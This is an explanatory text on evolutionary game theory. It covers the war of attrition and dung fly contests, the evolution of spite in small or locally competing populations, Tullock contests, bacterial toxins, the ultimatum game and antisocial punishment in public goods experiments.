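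With V = 10, suppose an animal announces a limit of 6. Its rival can stay until it leaves and collect 10 − 6 = 4, while the announcer loses 6. If the animal announces a limit of 15 instead, no rival can profit by outlasting it. But against rivals that ignore the announcement and choose their limits from the exponential distribution, the announcer earns zero on average, like everyone else. When two animals that both announce 15 meet, their average payoff is −10. Maynard Smith concluded that selection will oppose any tendency to reveal how long an animal will stay, and that animals should display at constant intensity until they leave.

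The argument is weaker for high limits than for low ones. A rival that ignores the announcement of an animal truly committed to 15 loses about 5.5 on average, while one that believes it and leaves loses nothing. Selection could therefore favour rivals that give way, and the commitment would then benefit the announcer. This can happen only if the announcer cannot back out and its rivals can tell that it cannot.

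Maynard Smith found some support for his model in Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish. Their contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end. The model did not explain why the fish used so many different displays.

Later evidence from birds is mixed. According to Hurd's *Honest Signaling* (2010), Peter Caryl found in 1979 that few threat displays led to an attack more than half the time, and that different displays by the same species were followed by attack about equally often. Reviewers in the early 2000s pointed out that threat displays consistently predict attack, though weakly. Game theorists have also shown that honest threats can be stable when fights are dangerous, because a weak animal that bluffs may provoke an attack and both sides want to avoid a damaging fight. The war of attrition leaves out these dangers because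 rivals lose only time.

### Settling the contest at once

In *Game theory*, a 1997 Web of Stories interview, Maynard Smith imagined two people playing the war of attrition for $10. They would make nothing on average, so sensible people would toss a coin instead and average $5 each. Animals cannot toss coins, but he realised that the coin only introduces a difference between the players. Any difference that both animals can see would do, such as which arrived first.

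Suppose each animal is the first arrival in half its contests. The rule is to stay for up to 12 when first and to leave at once when second. If everyone follows it, nobody waits and the average payoff is 5. Consider two mutants that ignore who came first:

- One that always stays for 4 wins when it is first but wastes 4 when it is second, so it averages 3.
- One that always stays for 13 wins every contest but pays 12 for half of them, so it averages 4.

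The first arrival's limit must be greater than V, because otherwise the second could profit by outlasting it, but when everyone follows the rule the first arrival never has to wait. The rule can also invade a population that uses the exponential distribution. While animals that follow the rule are rare, they earn zero like everyone else. But they earn 5 when they meet each other, while an animal that draws its limit from the exponential distribution earns only about 3 against them.

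This is the same logic as the Bourgeois rule for dangerous fights, and here too the reverse rule is equally stable. In Web of Stories' *Geoffrey Parker's dung flies*, Maynard Smith objected that the reverse rule leads to an endless series of moves, because each new owner must leave when the next animal arrives. A Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, nevertheless appears to follow it. According to American Scientist, when a disturbed spider enters another's hiding place, the resident leaves to find a new one. The displaced resident may then displace a third spider, and so on until one finds an empty place.

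An irrelevant difference between rivals can also produce less extreme results. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) studied rivals who each know only their own valuation of the prize. They found a continuum of equilibria in which the two sides behave differently, even if the visible difference between them doesn't affect payoffs.

### Other costs and prizes

Bishop and Cannings also solved a more general game in which the prize and the cost can both change during the contest. If the prize is worth f(x) at time x and the cost so far is g(x), the stable density of limits, when one exists, is

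p(x) = [g′(x)/f(x)] exp(−∫₀ˣ [g′(t)/f(t)] dt)

An animal that is still displaying at time x therefore leaves at the rate g′(x)/f(x), the rate at which its cost is rising divided by the current value of the prize. Animals leave sooner if displaying becomes more tiring or the prize loses value. If the prize keeps its value, the two animals' combined costs still equal that value on average, however cost rises with time.

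The expected gain is no longer zero when animals value the prize differently and don't know how much their rivals value it. Bishop and colleagues describe a version in which animals that value the prize more always stay longer than those that value it less. Suppose half the animals are hungry and value a piece of food at 15, while the rest value it at 5. The less hungry animals all leave within about 3.5 units of time and gain nothing on average. The hungry animals stay longer and gain 5 on average.

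Most animals leave sooner when they have more rivals. Haigh and Cannings studied a contest in which several animals each choose at the start the longest they will stay, and the last to leave wins the only prize. By their formula, when the prize is worth 10, half the animals choose limits below 6.9 in a contest between two, 2.9 among three and 0.6 among five.

In all these versions, displaying has a direct cost. Eriksson, Lindgren and Lundh removed that cost in *War of attrition with implicit time cost*. In their model, the winner of a contest scores 1 and the loser scores k, a value between 0 and 1. Time matters only because an animal in a long contest cannot enter others, so patient animals win more often but compete less often. The replicator equation determines how the mix of waiting limits in the population changes.

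In the main version of the model, the population settles into a stable mixture when k is above about 0.17. Below that, the distribution of limits keeps cycling. Simulations from five very different starting mixtures produced almost the same long-run result.

A mixture may not be evolutionarily stable even if the population returns to it. When k is between about 0.17 and 0.52, some small groups of invaders can at first do better than the residents, but the population eventually returns to its old mixture. Above 0.52, Eriksson and colleagues found no invaders with this early advantage, but they did not prove that none exist. The thresholds also depend on how quickly free animals find new opponents.

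### Do dung flies fight a war of attrition?

In *Dung Fly Struggles*, Parker and Thompson (1980) tested the model on male dung flies, which compete for females around fresh cattle droppings. A male guards his mate while she lays her eggs, and other males try to take her. More than 90% of attackers withdraw almost immediately, but if an attacker touches the female, the two males struggle over her.

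Parker and Thompson timed 69 struggles, which lasted 28 seconds on average. Nobody can observe how long the winner would have stayed, so they calculated how long contests should last if both males chose their limits as the model predicts. If costs rise steadily with time, contest lengths should also follow an exponential distribution, with half the mean of the males' limits. The 69 struggles taken together fitted an exponential distribution well.

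Parker and Thompson also estimated that winning was worth about 3 to 22.5 fertilised eggs, depending on the stage of mating and which male won. When they used the model to infer this value from the length of the struggles, they got between 1.1 and 21.6 eggs. This agreement is weak evidence, because they knew only that struggling probably used between 5 and 100 times as much energy as searching for another female.

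The fit no longer held when Parker and Thompson separated the struggles by stage and winner. Males already holding the female won 52 struggles and attackers won 17. Evenly matched rivals should each win about half. Struggles that attackers won during egg-laying averaged 38 seconds and did not follow an exponential distribution. They concluded that the flies were probably not playing the symmetric game and that each male used the struggle to judge his rival's strength.

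In a follow-up, *Dung fly struggles*, Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker (1981) found more evidence for this. The larger the guarding male was relative to the attacker, the sooner the attacker gave up. Two small males struggled for about as long as two large ones, so relative size mattered more than absolute size. Guarding males also held on longer when the female had more eggs left to lay, but attackers seemed unable to tell how many were left.

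In other species, animals may persist according to their own strength without judging their rival's. American Scientist describes a version of the war of attrition for damselflies, in which each male knows only his own fat reserves. If reserves vary enough between males, the stable strategy is to use up to a fixed share of them, at least half. The fatter male then always wins, even though neither male has assessed the other. In real contests longer than 500 seconds, the loser's reserves explained 29% of the variation in length and the difference between the two males' reserves explained 14%, both too little to settle whether males assess their rivals.

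*All by myself* (Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto, 2019) combined results from many species. Contests between randomly paired rivals lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but their length was not consistently related to the winner's strength. This pattern is expected if the loser leaves when it reaches its own limit. Pinto and colleagues concluded that most species settle contests as war-of-attrition models predict, although in most species the animals' behaviour during contests conflicted with the models' assumptions.

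## When does it pay to harm a rival at a cost to oneself?

Animals that fight or wait in the models so far do so to win something. A spiteful animal wins nothing, but in 1970 Hamilton showed that selection can sometimes favour spite. Suppose an act costs the actor c and the victim d, both measured in offspring, and let R be the genetic relatedness between them. A gene for the act spreads if

−c − Rd > 0

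Relatedness (R) here compares the victim with the average member of the population. R is positive if the victim is more likely than average to carry the actor's gene, and negative if it is less likely. The condition can hold only when R is below −c/d, which is negative because c and d are both positive. If the act harms the victim five times as much as the actor, R must be below −0.2. The gene then spreads because the act mostly removes competitors that don't carry it.

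An animal can meet this condition by recognising and attacking individuals unlike itself. In a small population, it can do so without recognising anybody.

### Harm in small populations

An animal doesn't attack itself, so a spiteful animal's possible victims include slightly fewer spiteful animals than the population as a whole. In a population of N, this makes the relatedness between an attacker and a random victim −1/(N − 1). Hamilton's condition becomes

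d/(N − 1) > c

Comparing payoffs gives the same result. Suppose each spiteful animal loses c to do harm d to one of the N − 1 others, chosen at random. A spiteful animal has one fewer potential attacker than a peaceful one, because it doesn't attack itself. Compared with a peaceful animal, it therefore loses c but avoids an expected harm of d/(N − 1).

Suppose an attack does d = 10 units of harm to its victim and c = 2 to the attacker. In a population of five, a spiteful animal avoids the 10/4 = 2.5 units of harm that each peaceful rival suffers on average, but loses 2 by attacking, so it does better than they do by 0.5. In a population of 50, it avoids only 10/49, or about 0.2, and still loses 2. Spite breaks even in a population of six. If all five animals in the smaller population become spiteful, each loses 2 by attacking and an average of 10 from being attacked, so they are on average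 12 units worse off than if nobody attacked.

### Can more valuable help make spite more likely?

The philosophers Patrick Forber and Rory Smead drew an uncomfortable conclusion from this condition in 2014. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, sets out their game, in which helping costs nothing and withholding help costs a:

| | Meets a helper | Meets a spiteful individual |
|---|---|---|
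| **Helper** | b | 1 |
| **Spiteful individual** | b − a | 1 − a |

An individual earns more by helping, whoever it meets. But withholding help deprives the other of b − 1, so selection favours spite when (b − 1)/(N − 1) is greater than a. With a = 0.1 and N = 100, this happens when b exceeds 10.9. Withholding help does more damage when the help is more valuable, and in Forber and Smead's simulations spite took over more often as b rose, especially in populations as small as 25.

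Forber and Smead also found that spite could spread by chance. Withholding help lowers a player's own payoff by 0.1 whether helpers earn 2 or 200, so as b rises this loss becomes a smaller share of total fitness and selection against spite weakens. When they removed the advantage that spite has in small populations, selection never favoured it, but as b rose its probability of taking over still approached one half, which is the probability that chance alone gives to two strategies that start out equally common. A single spiteful newcomer in a population of N would take over with a probability of about 1/N.

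Heydon tried two changes to the game and calls both partial solutions. One adds a cost when two spiteful individuals meet, as when they quarrel and get hurt. The other adds a benefit when two helpers meet, as when they hunt together. Suppose a = 0.1, N = 100, b = 26 and the extra cost or benefit is 1. By Heydon's formulas, spite can still invade despite the extra cost, because a lone spiteful individual never meets another, but it stops spreading at about 16% of the population. The extra benefit prevents spite from invading a population of helpers unless b exceeds about 109, but spite still wins if helpers are already rare.

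Neither change removes the effect of chance, so Heydon concludes that the paradox survives in a weaker form. Its importance depends on the number of competitors. In the original game with a = 0.1, selection would favour spite in a population of 1,000 only if b exceeded about 101.

### Why small populations have more hawks

The usual definition of an ESS assumes a population so large that a mutant has no effect on the average payoff of the others. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the concept to small populations, where even a single mutant, the smallest possible invasion, can affect the residents' payoffs. A strategy is stable in this sense if no single mutant gets a higher payoff than the residents get in its presence. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, explains that animals following such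 a strategy behave as if they were maximising their own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. A mutant can therefore spread while lowering its own payoff if it lowers the residents' average by more.

This changes the result of the Hawk-Dove game. Suppose the residents play hawk with probability p, and consider a mutant that plays hawk in a contest where it would otherwise have played dove:

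1. Its own payoff changes by (V − pC)/2 on average, as in a large population.
2. An opponent that plays hawk now has to fight, and its expected payoff falls from V to (V − C)/2. An opponent that plays dove gets nothing instead of V/2. The average loss to the opponent is (V + pC)/2.
3. The opponent is one of N − 1 residents, so the residents' average falls by (V + pC)/(2(N − 1)).

The mutant gains on the residents if (V − pC)/2 + (V + pC)/(2(N − 1)) is positive. Setting this to zero gives the stable probability of playing hawk:

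p = (V/C) × N/(N − 2)

If the formula gives more than 1, every animal always plays hawk. The table shows the results for V = 2 and C = 10.

| Population size | Hawk share | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 100% | −4 |

The formula divides by zero when there are only two animals, but a hawk still never falls behind its only rival, because it does better than a dove and as well as another hawk. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) states Schaffer's condition for two players as the requirement that a stable strategy never earn less than whatever it plays against. Hawk meets this condition however severe the injuries are.

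The formula applies to animals that randomise between hawk and dove. If each animal always plays the same strategy, hawks and doves get the same average payoff when the share of hawks is V/C + 1/N, which is 30% in a population of ten if V/C is 0.2.

### When success depends on beating one's opponent

Rothstein (1979) and Knowlton and Parker (1979) separately concluded that selection could support only a little indiscriminate spite, and only in small populations. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, showed that such spite can also spread in an infinite population if each individual's success depends on how it did against the opponent it just met.

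In their model, two random individuals play a game, and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's strategy. The probability of switching is proportional to the difference between their payoffs. Write xᵢ for the share of the population using strategy i, and aᵢⱼ for the payoff to i against j. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ)

The ordinary replicator equation compares a strategy's average payoff against all opponents with the population average. Here, a strategy spreads only by doing better than the opponents it meets. In the Hawk-Dove game, a meeting between two hawks or two doves cannot change the share of hawks. A hawk that meets a dove gets V and the dove gets nothing. If x is the share of hawks, the equation becomes

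dx/dt = x(1 − x)V

C has dropped out, because when a hawk gets hurt in a fight, the winner is also a hawk. Hawks therefore take over no matter how dangerous fighting is. With V = 2, the average payoff in the final population is −4 if C is 10, and −499 if C is 1,000.

Morgan and Steiglitz also considered intermediate cases, in which selection acts on an individual's own payoff minus α times its opponent's. When α is 0, this is the ordinary replicator equation, and when α is 1, only the difference between the two opponents counts. The stable share of hawks is

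(V/C) × (1 + α)/(1 − α)

or 100% if this exceeds 1. Setting α to 1/(N − 1) gives the same result as Schaffer's condition for a population of N. In simulations with 1,000 individuals, V = 0.4 and C = 0.6, the number of hawks settled at 667 when α was 0 and 815 when it was 0.1. It reached 1,000 when α was 0.2. Morgan and Steiglitz expected α to be small in nature, because an animal's success usually depends on the whole population as well as its latest opponent.

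They described the result as spite in exactly Hamilton's sense. This holds if we count payoffs, since hawks spread even when doves earn more on average. But a hawk that beats a dove also gains a copy of itself. If we count copies instead, as West and colleagues count surviving offspring, the hawk has benefited and its behaviour is selfish.

Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, asked which value of α would win if populations with different values competed. The winning value was 0 in one prisoner's dilemma and 1 in another. These results are hard to apply to real populations. In Karev's equations, a population of defectors grows at 1 − α times the payoff for mutual defection, so the winning value can depend on whether that payoff is positive or negative, and adding the same amount to every payoff could reverse the result.

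### Overspending to win a prize

A rival can also do harm simply by trying harder. In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest that works like a lottery. Each contestant spends money or effort, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Firms that lobby for the same government licence are in roughly this position. If two rivals spend x and y on a prize worth 100, the expected payoff to the one that spends x is

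100x/(x + y) − x

Spending one more unit raises expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)². A contestant that cares only about its own payoff spends until this gain equals 1. In the Nash equilibrium, both spend the same amount, so the gain is 100/(4x) and each spends 25 and earns 50 − 25 = 25.

If selection acts on the difference between the two payoffs, a rival benefits both from raising its own chance of winning and from lowering the other's. Spending one more unit therefore widens the gap between their expected winnings by 200y/(x + y)², twice the increase in the spender's own expected winnings. At equilibrium both rivals spend the same amount, so 200/(4x) = 1 and x = 50. Each rival spends 50 and earns nothing on average.

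The higher level of spending invades because it lowers the rival's payoff more than the spender's own. If both rivals spend 25 and one raises its spending to 50, it wins two times out of three. Its expected payoff falls by 8.3, from 25 to 16.7, while its rival's falls by 16.7, from 25 to 8.3.

With n rivals and a prize of V, each spends (n − 1)V/n² at the Nash equilibrium and V/n when selection acts on relative success. Ten rivals competing for a prize of 100 would therefore spend only slightly more under such selection, 10 each instead of 9. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) finds that rivals selected on relative success can together spend more than the prize is worth when small differences in spending have a larger effect on who wins. For example, if the chance of winning depends on spending raised to the power 1.5, two such rivals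 each spend 75 on a prize of 100 and lose 25 on average.

Leininger argues that this behaviour looks less strange if the losers provide the prize. When the winner of a two-sided contest takes 100 from the loser, winning leaves a contestant 200 better off than losing. Contestants that care only about their own payoffs would then also spend 50 each. Spending alone therefore doesn't show whether rivals are spiteful or have more to lose than it seems.

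Selection on relative success still raises spending when contestants don't know how many rivals they will face. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, found that spending rises by a factor of n/(n − 1) when each of n possible contestants takes part only with some probability. If entering has a cost, contestants also enter at least as often as at the Nash equilibrium.

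Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objected that the imitation behind such results is implausible because it can lead contestants to act against their own interests. People who lose money on average could stay out of the contest. The objection is weaker for animals or programs that inherit their behaviour and cannot reconsider it.

Selection on relative success can also make rivals reject a peaceful settlement. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) modelled pairs of players who can accept a given division of a prize or fight a lottery contest for all of it. Suppose the population consists of two equally strong players and the prize is 100. If each cares only about its own payoff, it expects 25 from fighting, so it will accept a share of 40. Under selection on relative success, a player offered 40 does better to fight, because accepting would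 leave it 20 behind its rival, while fighting leaves neither player ahead on average. Konrad and Morath found that players accept a wider range of divisions as the number of players increases.

### Local competition

Whether spite spreads depends less on the size of the population than on how many of its members compete with each other. Suppose 1,000 animals live in 200 groups of five, and a spiteful animal gives up 2 units of fitness to reduce another group member's by 10. If the offspring of all the groups compete for the same places, the relevant N is 1,000 and spite fails. But if each group has a fixed number of places for its own offspring, each animal competes with only four others, so N is five and spite spreads.

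Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, showed that local competition lets spite evolve under less restrictive conditions than biologists had assumed. Many earlier models that found selection for spite had included local competition as an unstated assumption. Gardner and West also found that local competition can help "greenbeard" genes, whose carriers recognise each other, to spread by harming individuals that lack the gene.

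Karev describes a mathematical version of the same idea, which Hilbe published in 2011. The population is infinite, but individuals interact and reproduce in random groups of N. Strategies spread as they do in Morgan and Steiglitz's equation with α = 1/(N − 1), but at a different speed. An infinite population divided into small groups can therefore favour as much spite as a single small population.

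### Bacterial toxins

Bacteria provide some of the best evidence for these conditions. Many make bacteriocins, toxins that kill competing bacteria, often only those of closely related strains. As *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach to medical intervention* explains, the genes for a toxin sit next to genes that make the cell immune to it. The toxin therefore mainly kills unrelated cells, which leaves more resources for the producer's relatives.

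In many species, a cell has to burst to release its toxin, which kills it. *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance in clinical and laboratory strains* notes that usually only a small fraction of cells make the toxin at any one time, while their genetically identical neighbours survive and benefit. The dead cell cannot gain anything later, which removes a common difficulty in identifying spite. However, *The territorial nature of aggression in biofilms* points out that the same act is cooperation from the neighbours' point of view.

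The theory predicts that toxin production peaks when relatedness among neighbouring bacteria is intermediate. If a producer has few relatives nearby, killing competitors does little to help its kin. If nearly all its neighbours are relatives, it has few competitors to kill. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, tested part of this prediction in a bacterium that infects people. Selection favoured toxin producers more when competition was local than when it was global, and more at intermediate than at high relatedness. The experiment did not test the predicted decline at low relatedness.

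Infections provide indirect support. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes experiments on bacteriocin-producing parasites by Massey and colleagues and by Bashey and colleagues. Infections with several strains killed fewer hosts than infections with a single strain, as one would expect if the parasites were killing each other.

Mixing also affects whether toxin-producing bacteria survive. According to *Toxin production spontaneously becomes regulated by local cell density in evolving bacterial populations*, models predict that producers cannot persist in a well-mixed environment such as a shaken flask, because cells that keep the immunity but stop making the toxin avoid its cost and take over. On a surface such as an agar plate, where cells affect mainly their neighbours, producers and sensitive cells can coexist.

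### When individuals choose their partners

Spiteful individuals also gain an advantage if they meet peaceful ones more often than chance would predict. Simulations have shown that when individuals can choose their partners, avoiding the spiteful ones can help spite to spread.

In one set of simulations, each of 50 agents chose another to visit at every step. When two social agents met, each received a payoff of 1. A spiteful agent gave up c to reduce its partner's payoff by b, with b + c = 1. When a spiteful agent met a social one, the spiteful agent received b and the social agent received c. Two spiteful agents received nothing. Agents visited partners more often if earlier visits had given them high payoffs, and sometimes copied agents with a higher average payoff per meeting.

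Both types learned to visit social agents, so spiteful agents had few visitors and nearly all their meetings were with social agents they had chosen. Social agents still received visits from spiteful ones. A spiteful agent that visits one social agent and receives no visits averages b. If that social agent also visits one social agent and receives a visit from another, it averages (1 + 1 + c)/3. The spiteful agent does better when b is greater than 0.75, which means that its spite makes the social agent lose more than three times as much as it loses itself.

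This result depends on how agents measure success. Social agents take part in more meetings, so their total payoff is higher even when their average is lower. When agents copied those with the highest total payoff, spite quickly died out. Spite also failed when agents forgot old experiences too slowly, because they kept visiting agents that had switched from social to spiteful. In a version based on the Moran process, spite still often took over, but less reliably.

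### Spite in the ultimatum game

Economists often use the ultimatum game to study spite in people. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people frequently reject offers below 30% of the sum.

Evolutionary models usually simplify the ultimatum game to two offers, such as 0.1 and 0.5 of the sum, and let each player take both roles. A selfish player offers 0.1 and accepts anything. A fair player offers 0.5 and rejects 0.1. A spiteful player offers 0.1 but rejects the same offer from others.

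When two selfish players meet, each earns 0.9 as proposer and 0.1 as responder, or 1 in total. A spiteful player that meets a selfish one rejects the offer of 0.1 and so deprives the other of 0.9. The condition for small populations then gives 0.9/(N − 1) > 0.1, so spite can invade a selfish population only if it has fewer than ten members.

Spiteful players can also help fairness spread. Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, found that adding spiteful strategies to a finite population offset the advantage that selfish players gained from exploiting altruists, who accept any offer. Against a spiteful player, a fair player earns 0.5 and a selfish one 0.1. Larger populations contained less spite, as the theory for small populations suggests.

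Prejudice can favour spite even in large populations. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) divided players into prejudiced and unprejudiced types. Prejudiced players raise low offers to each other and reduce high demands, by an amount that measures the strength of their prejudice. With offers of 0.1 and 0.5, the share of spiteful players jumped when this amount reached 0.2, and the jump became clearer as the population grew.

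The rules of the game suggest why. At 0.2, two prejudiced spiteful players offer each other 0.3 and demand 0.3, so they agree and earn 1 each. Below 0.2, they reject each other's offers and earn nothing. The strategy that spreads is therefore spiteful mainly towards outsiders.

Spite may also preserve a shared resource. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) models the owner of a renewable resource who repeatedly negotiates with a partner who helps to harvest it. An agreement depletes the resource, while a rejected offer lets it recover. When the resource grew back slowly, spite dominated while the resource was depleted, and the resulting rejections allowed it to recover. Fair behaviour then became common. When the resource grew back quickly, fairness mostly prevailed without this cycle. The rejections are spiteful if we count only the current round, but both players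 may later benefit from a larger harvest.

Rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game doesn't by itself show that a person is spiteful. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, compared people's rejections with their choices in a dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. In two large experiments, some of those who rejected low offers divided the money fairly as dictators, while others did not. The fair group may have been enforcing a norm of fairness, but this cannot explain why the unfair group gave up money to leave someone else with nothing.

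## Why can punishment of cooperators evolve?

A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game has a grievance, but in other experiments people pay to harm players whose generosity has benefited them. Researchers call this antisocial punishment and study it mainly in the public goods game, where several players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits them all.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a public goods game with four players, who each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a shared fund. Each token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one token is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. The players then see each other's contributions and can buy deduction points, which each cost the buyer one token and take three from the target.

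Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The fund pays each player 60 × 0.4 = 24 tokens. If each contributor then buys three points against the free-rider, the round ends like this:

| | Each contributor | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| **Tokens kept** | 0 | 20 |
| **Payment from the fund** | 24 | 24 |
| **Total before punishment** | 24 | 44 |
| **Total after punishment** | 21 | 17 |

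If the fourth player had also contributed 20 tokens, everyone would have earned 32. The player therefore earns 12 tokens more by free-riding than by contributing if nobody punishes them, and 15 fewer if all three contributors do.

However, punishing costs each contributor 3 tokens. A contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two finishes with 24 tokens, while they finish with 21. The free-rider still earns less than by contributing. Because of this second-order free-rider problem, selection should favour contributors who don't punish, and free-riding again earns more than contributing once punishers are rare.

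The free-rider can also spend 3 tokens to take 9 from a contributor, which puts the free-rider further ahead. In a very small population, this relative gain can be enough for spite to spread. But when each token spent removes three, players who attack others at random only break even in a population of four, so in larger populations antisocial punishers need some other advantage.

### Why early models were optimistic

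Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, found that punishers could become established in a population if players were free to stay out of the game. Players who do so, called loners, get a fixed payoff that is higher than they would get among defectors, who contribute nothing, but lower than they would get among cooperators.

Without punishment, defectors replace cooperators, loners replace defectors, cooperators replace loners, and the cycle repeats. Each time loners take over, cooperators who punish defectors get another chance to spread, and once they are common, defectors cannot invade. In Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment*, Hauert's co-author Karl Sigmund compared this to a game of cops and robbers in which the robbers win if everyone has to take part, but "everyone becomes a cop" if people can stay out.

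In this model, however, only cooperators could punish. It had four strategies: cooperators, cooperators who punish defectors, defectors, and loners. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that this set of strategies favours cooperation from the start. Two of the four strategies cooperate, so random mutation alone would produce twice as many cooperators as defectors.

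### What happens when anyone can punish

In 2010, Rand and three colleagues modelled a prisoner's dilemma between neighbours on a lattice and included defectors who punish cooperators. These punishers prevented cooperators from invading a population of defectors. In this model, individuals with low scores were more likely to die. Shimao and Nakamaru explain in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (2013) that under such a rule, a player who lowers a neighbour's score makes that neighbour more likely to die, and may then fill the empty site with its own offspring. Local competition can therefore favour punishing cooperators, as it can other kinds of spite.

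Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, found a different advantage in a well-mixed population. Their players contribute, defect or stay out, and separately decide whether to punish each of these three types, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Strategies spread by a Moran process in a population of 100, which plays in random groups of five. In the main example, each contributor puts in 1, the game triples the contributions and divides them among the participants, and a player who stays out gets 1. Punishing someone takes 0.3 from the punisher and 1 from the target.

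Rand and Nowak then repeated the calculation for 100,000 random combinations of these payoffs, assuming that mutations are very rare. On average, the population consisted of:

| | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No punishment** | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| **Only cooperators punish, and only defectors** | 87% | 6% | 8% |
| **Anyone can punish anyone** | 34% | 30% | 37% |

Allowing every kind of punishment cancelled the whole gain in cooperation. About 40% of the population now had strategies that punished cooperators, and 41% had strategies that punished defectors. Most antisocial punishers were loners, who made up about 31% of the population. Only 8% were defectors.

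The payoffs in the main example show how loners gain from punishing cooperators. Suppose one cooperator appears in a population of loners. The game needs at least two participants, so the cooperator earns 1 like everyone else. If a second cooperator appears and the two meet in a group, they each earn 2, and cooperators start to spread. But if the loners punish cooperators, the other members of the first cooperator's group reduce its payoff by 4, to −3. A loner has only a 4% chance of being in that group and loses 0.3 if it is, so loners still earn 0.99 on average.

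Defectors protect themselves in the same way by punishing loners, who would otherwise replace them. Each type gains by punishing whichever type could invade it. A strategy of punishing cooperators can also spread by chance while a population contains only loners, because with no cooperators to punish, it doesn't lower a player's payoff. The 40% figure therefore measures how many players would punish a cooperator, and actual attacks may be much rarer.

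More frequent mutation keeps potential victims in the population, so punishers lose more payoff by punishing. In simulations where 1% of offspring had a random new strategy, the share of antisocial punishers fell to 25%. Cooperation did not recover and remained at 34%.

Cooperation was most common when punishment was almost harmless. In a separate sample of 5,000 payoff combinations, those that produced more than 65% cooperation had an average fine of 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall. They also tended to have high returns on contributions. When Rand and Nowak made the game compulsory, defectors who punish cooperators were always the most common type. Cooperators and defectors can both punish in that version, but defectors also keep what they would have contributed.

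The result for the optional game depends on whether loners can take part in punishment. García and Traulsen compared the original four strategies and the full 24 with a set of nine, in which cooperators and defectors can punish each other but loners can neither punish nor be punished. With strong selection, cooperation was as common with nine strategies as with four. Defectors could still punish cooperators but not loners, so loners replaced defectors, and cooperators then replaced loners.

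The right assumption depends on the situation. If the public good is a group hunt, someone who stayed home may not know who did their share. But people who refuse to join a strike may know exactly who joined and be able to harm them afterwards.

### Do people punish cooperators?

Herrmann and colleagues ran their experiment with 1,120 students in 16 places, including Boston, Chengdu, Minsk and Muscat. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and nobody learned who had punished them. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the tokens, depending on the place.

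Punishment of free-riders differed only slightly between places, but antisocial punishment differed greatly, and contributions were lower where it was more common. In some places, antisocial punishment removed the benefit of having punishment. Rand and Nowak reanalysed the data and found that students in 11 places were significantly more likely to punish people who had contributed less than themselves than people who had contributed as much or more. They found no significant difference in Riyadh, Dnipropetrovsk, Minsk, Samara and Muscat.

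These figures include any punishment of someone who gave at least as much as the punisher, so some victims had given the same amount, not more. Revenge also explains part of the behaviour. Students punished high contributors more when they had been punished themselves in the previous round. They could not tell who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it.

Antisocial punishment seems to reduce cooperation partly by making punishment less effective at getting free-riders to contribute. Punished free-riders usually contributed more in the next round, but this response was much weaker in places with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.87). A free-rider has less reason to contribute if contributors get punished too. Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule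 of law. The study had only 16 groups of students, so it is hard to tell which of these differences between societies matters.

The students could not stay out of the game, so the experiment could not show whether the punishers would otherwise have been loners. Rand and Nowak tested this online. In one experiment, 73 people played both an optional and a compulsory game. Those who stayed out of the optional game contributed about 20 of their 40 cents in the compulsory one, while the others contributed about 31.

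In a second experiment, with 196 people, those who had stayed out of the optional game spent almost twice as much as the others on punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Each person played only once with any group, which rules out revenge for earlier punishment. The higher spending fits the model's prediction, but Rand and Nowak accepted that it could have other explanations. For instance, people who dislike group projects might resent having to join one.

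### What allows cooperation to survive

Cooperation can recover if players know in advance whether free-riders will face punishment. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) modelled institutions that some players fund before the game begins. They simulated a population of 50 who played in groups of five, with a mutation rate of 0.001. Each contribution cost 1 and was tripled and shared among the other four players. Funding an institution cost 0.7, and each funder raised the institution's fine on every player it targeted by 1.5.

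When players could not see which institutions existed, allowing institutions that fined cooperators reduced cooperation by about 6 percentage points. These antisocial institutions remained rare, but they gave defectors another way to replace cooperators. Once supporters of antisocial institutions make up more than about 12% of a population of cooperators, the average fine on a cooperator exceeds the 0.7 that each supporter pays.

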